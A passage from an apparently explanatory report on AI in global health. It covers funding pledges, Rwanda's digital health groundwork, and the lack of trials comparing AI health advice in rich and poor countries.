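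Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, called the foundation's pledge a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products. He also said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

Governments have done some of the groundwork themselves. In April 2025, Rwanda opened an AI lab in its National Health Intelligence Centre, which combines data from community health workers, clinics and hospitals. The country is also developing decision-support tools for its more than 60,000 community health workers. About 70% of the cases they see are malaria. Rwanda is one of the best-prepared countries in Africa, but the Global Fund's *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* estimates that its electronic record system is in only 60% of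 health facilities. The rest would need new software before they could use a tool like Penda's, which reads what the clinician types into the record.

Older, narrower programs, such as Delhi's tuberculosis campaign and Tanzania's eye screening, had shown the most results by late 2026. Both used software that does one job, and staff followed up with the people it flagged.

### The missing comparisons

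No published trial has put the same tool into clinics in a rich country and a poor one and measured the same outcome in both. The Oxford experiment tested only British adults, and the audit of real ChatGPT conversations covered India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan but no rich country. Without the same audit in a country such as Germany, nobody can tell whether people in poorer countries get worse advice than people in rich ones.

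Companies already hold some of the missing data. OpenAI could publish, for each country, how many people ask ChatGPT about health, how many of them use the free version, and which model answers them. This would cost almost nothing and give a direct estimate of the first factor in the formula.

Measuring the second and third factors requires fieldwork. Researchers would have to compare the AI with the care people now receive, which in many districts means a community health worker or a drug seller, and follow patients until they start treatment or give up seeking it. The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome have agreed to pay for locally led evaluations of AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity*. If those evaluations use the same outcomes as trials in rich countries, and record whether patients got the drugs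 or surgery they needed, they could supply most of the missing evidence.
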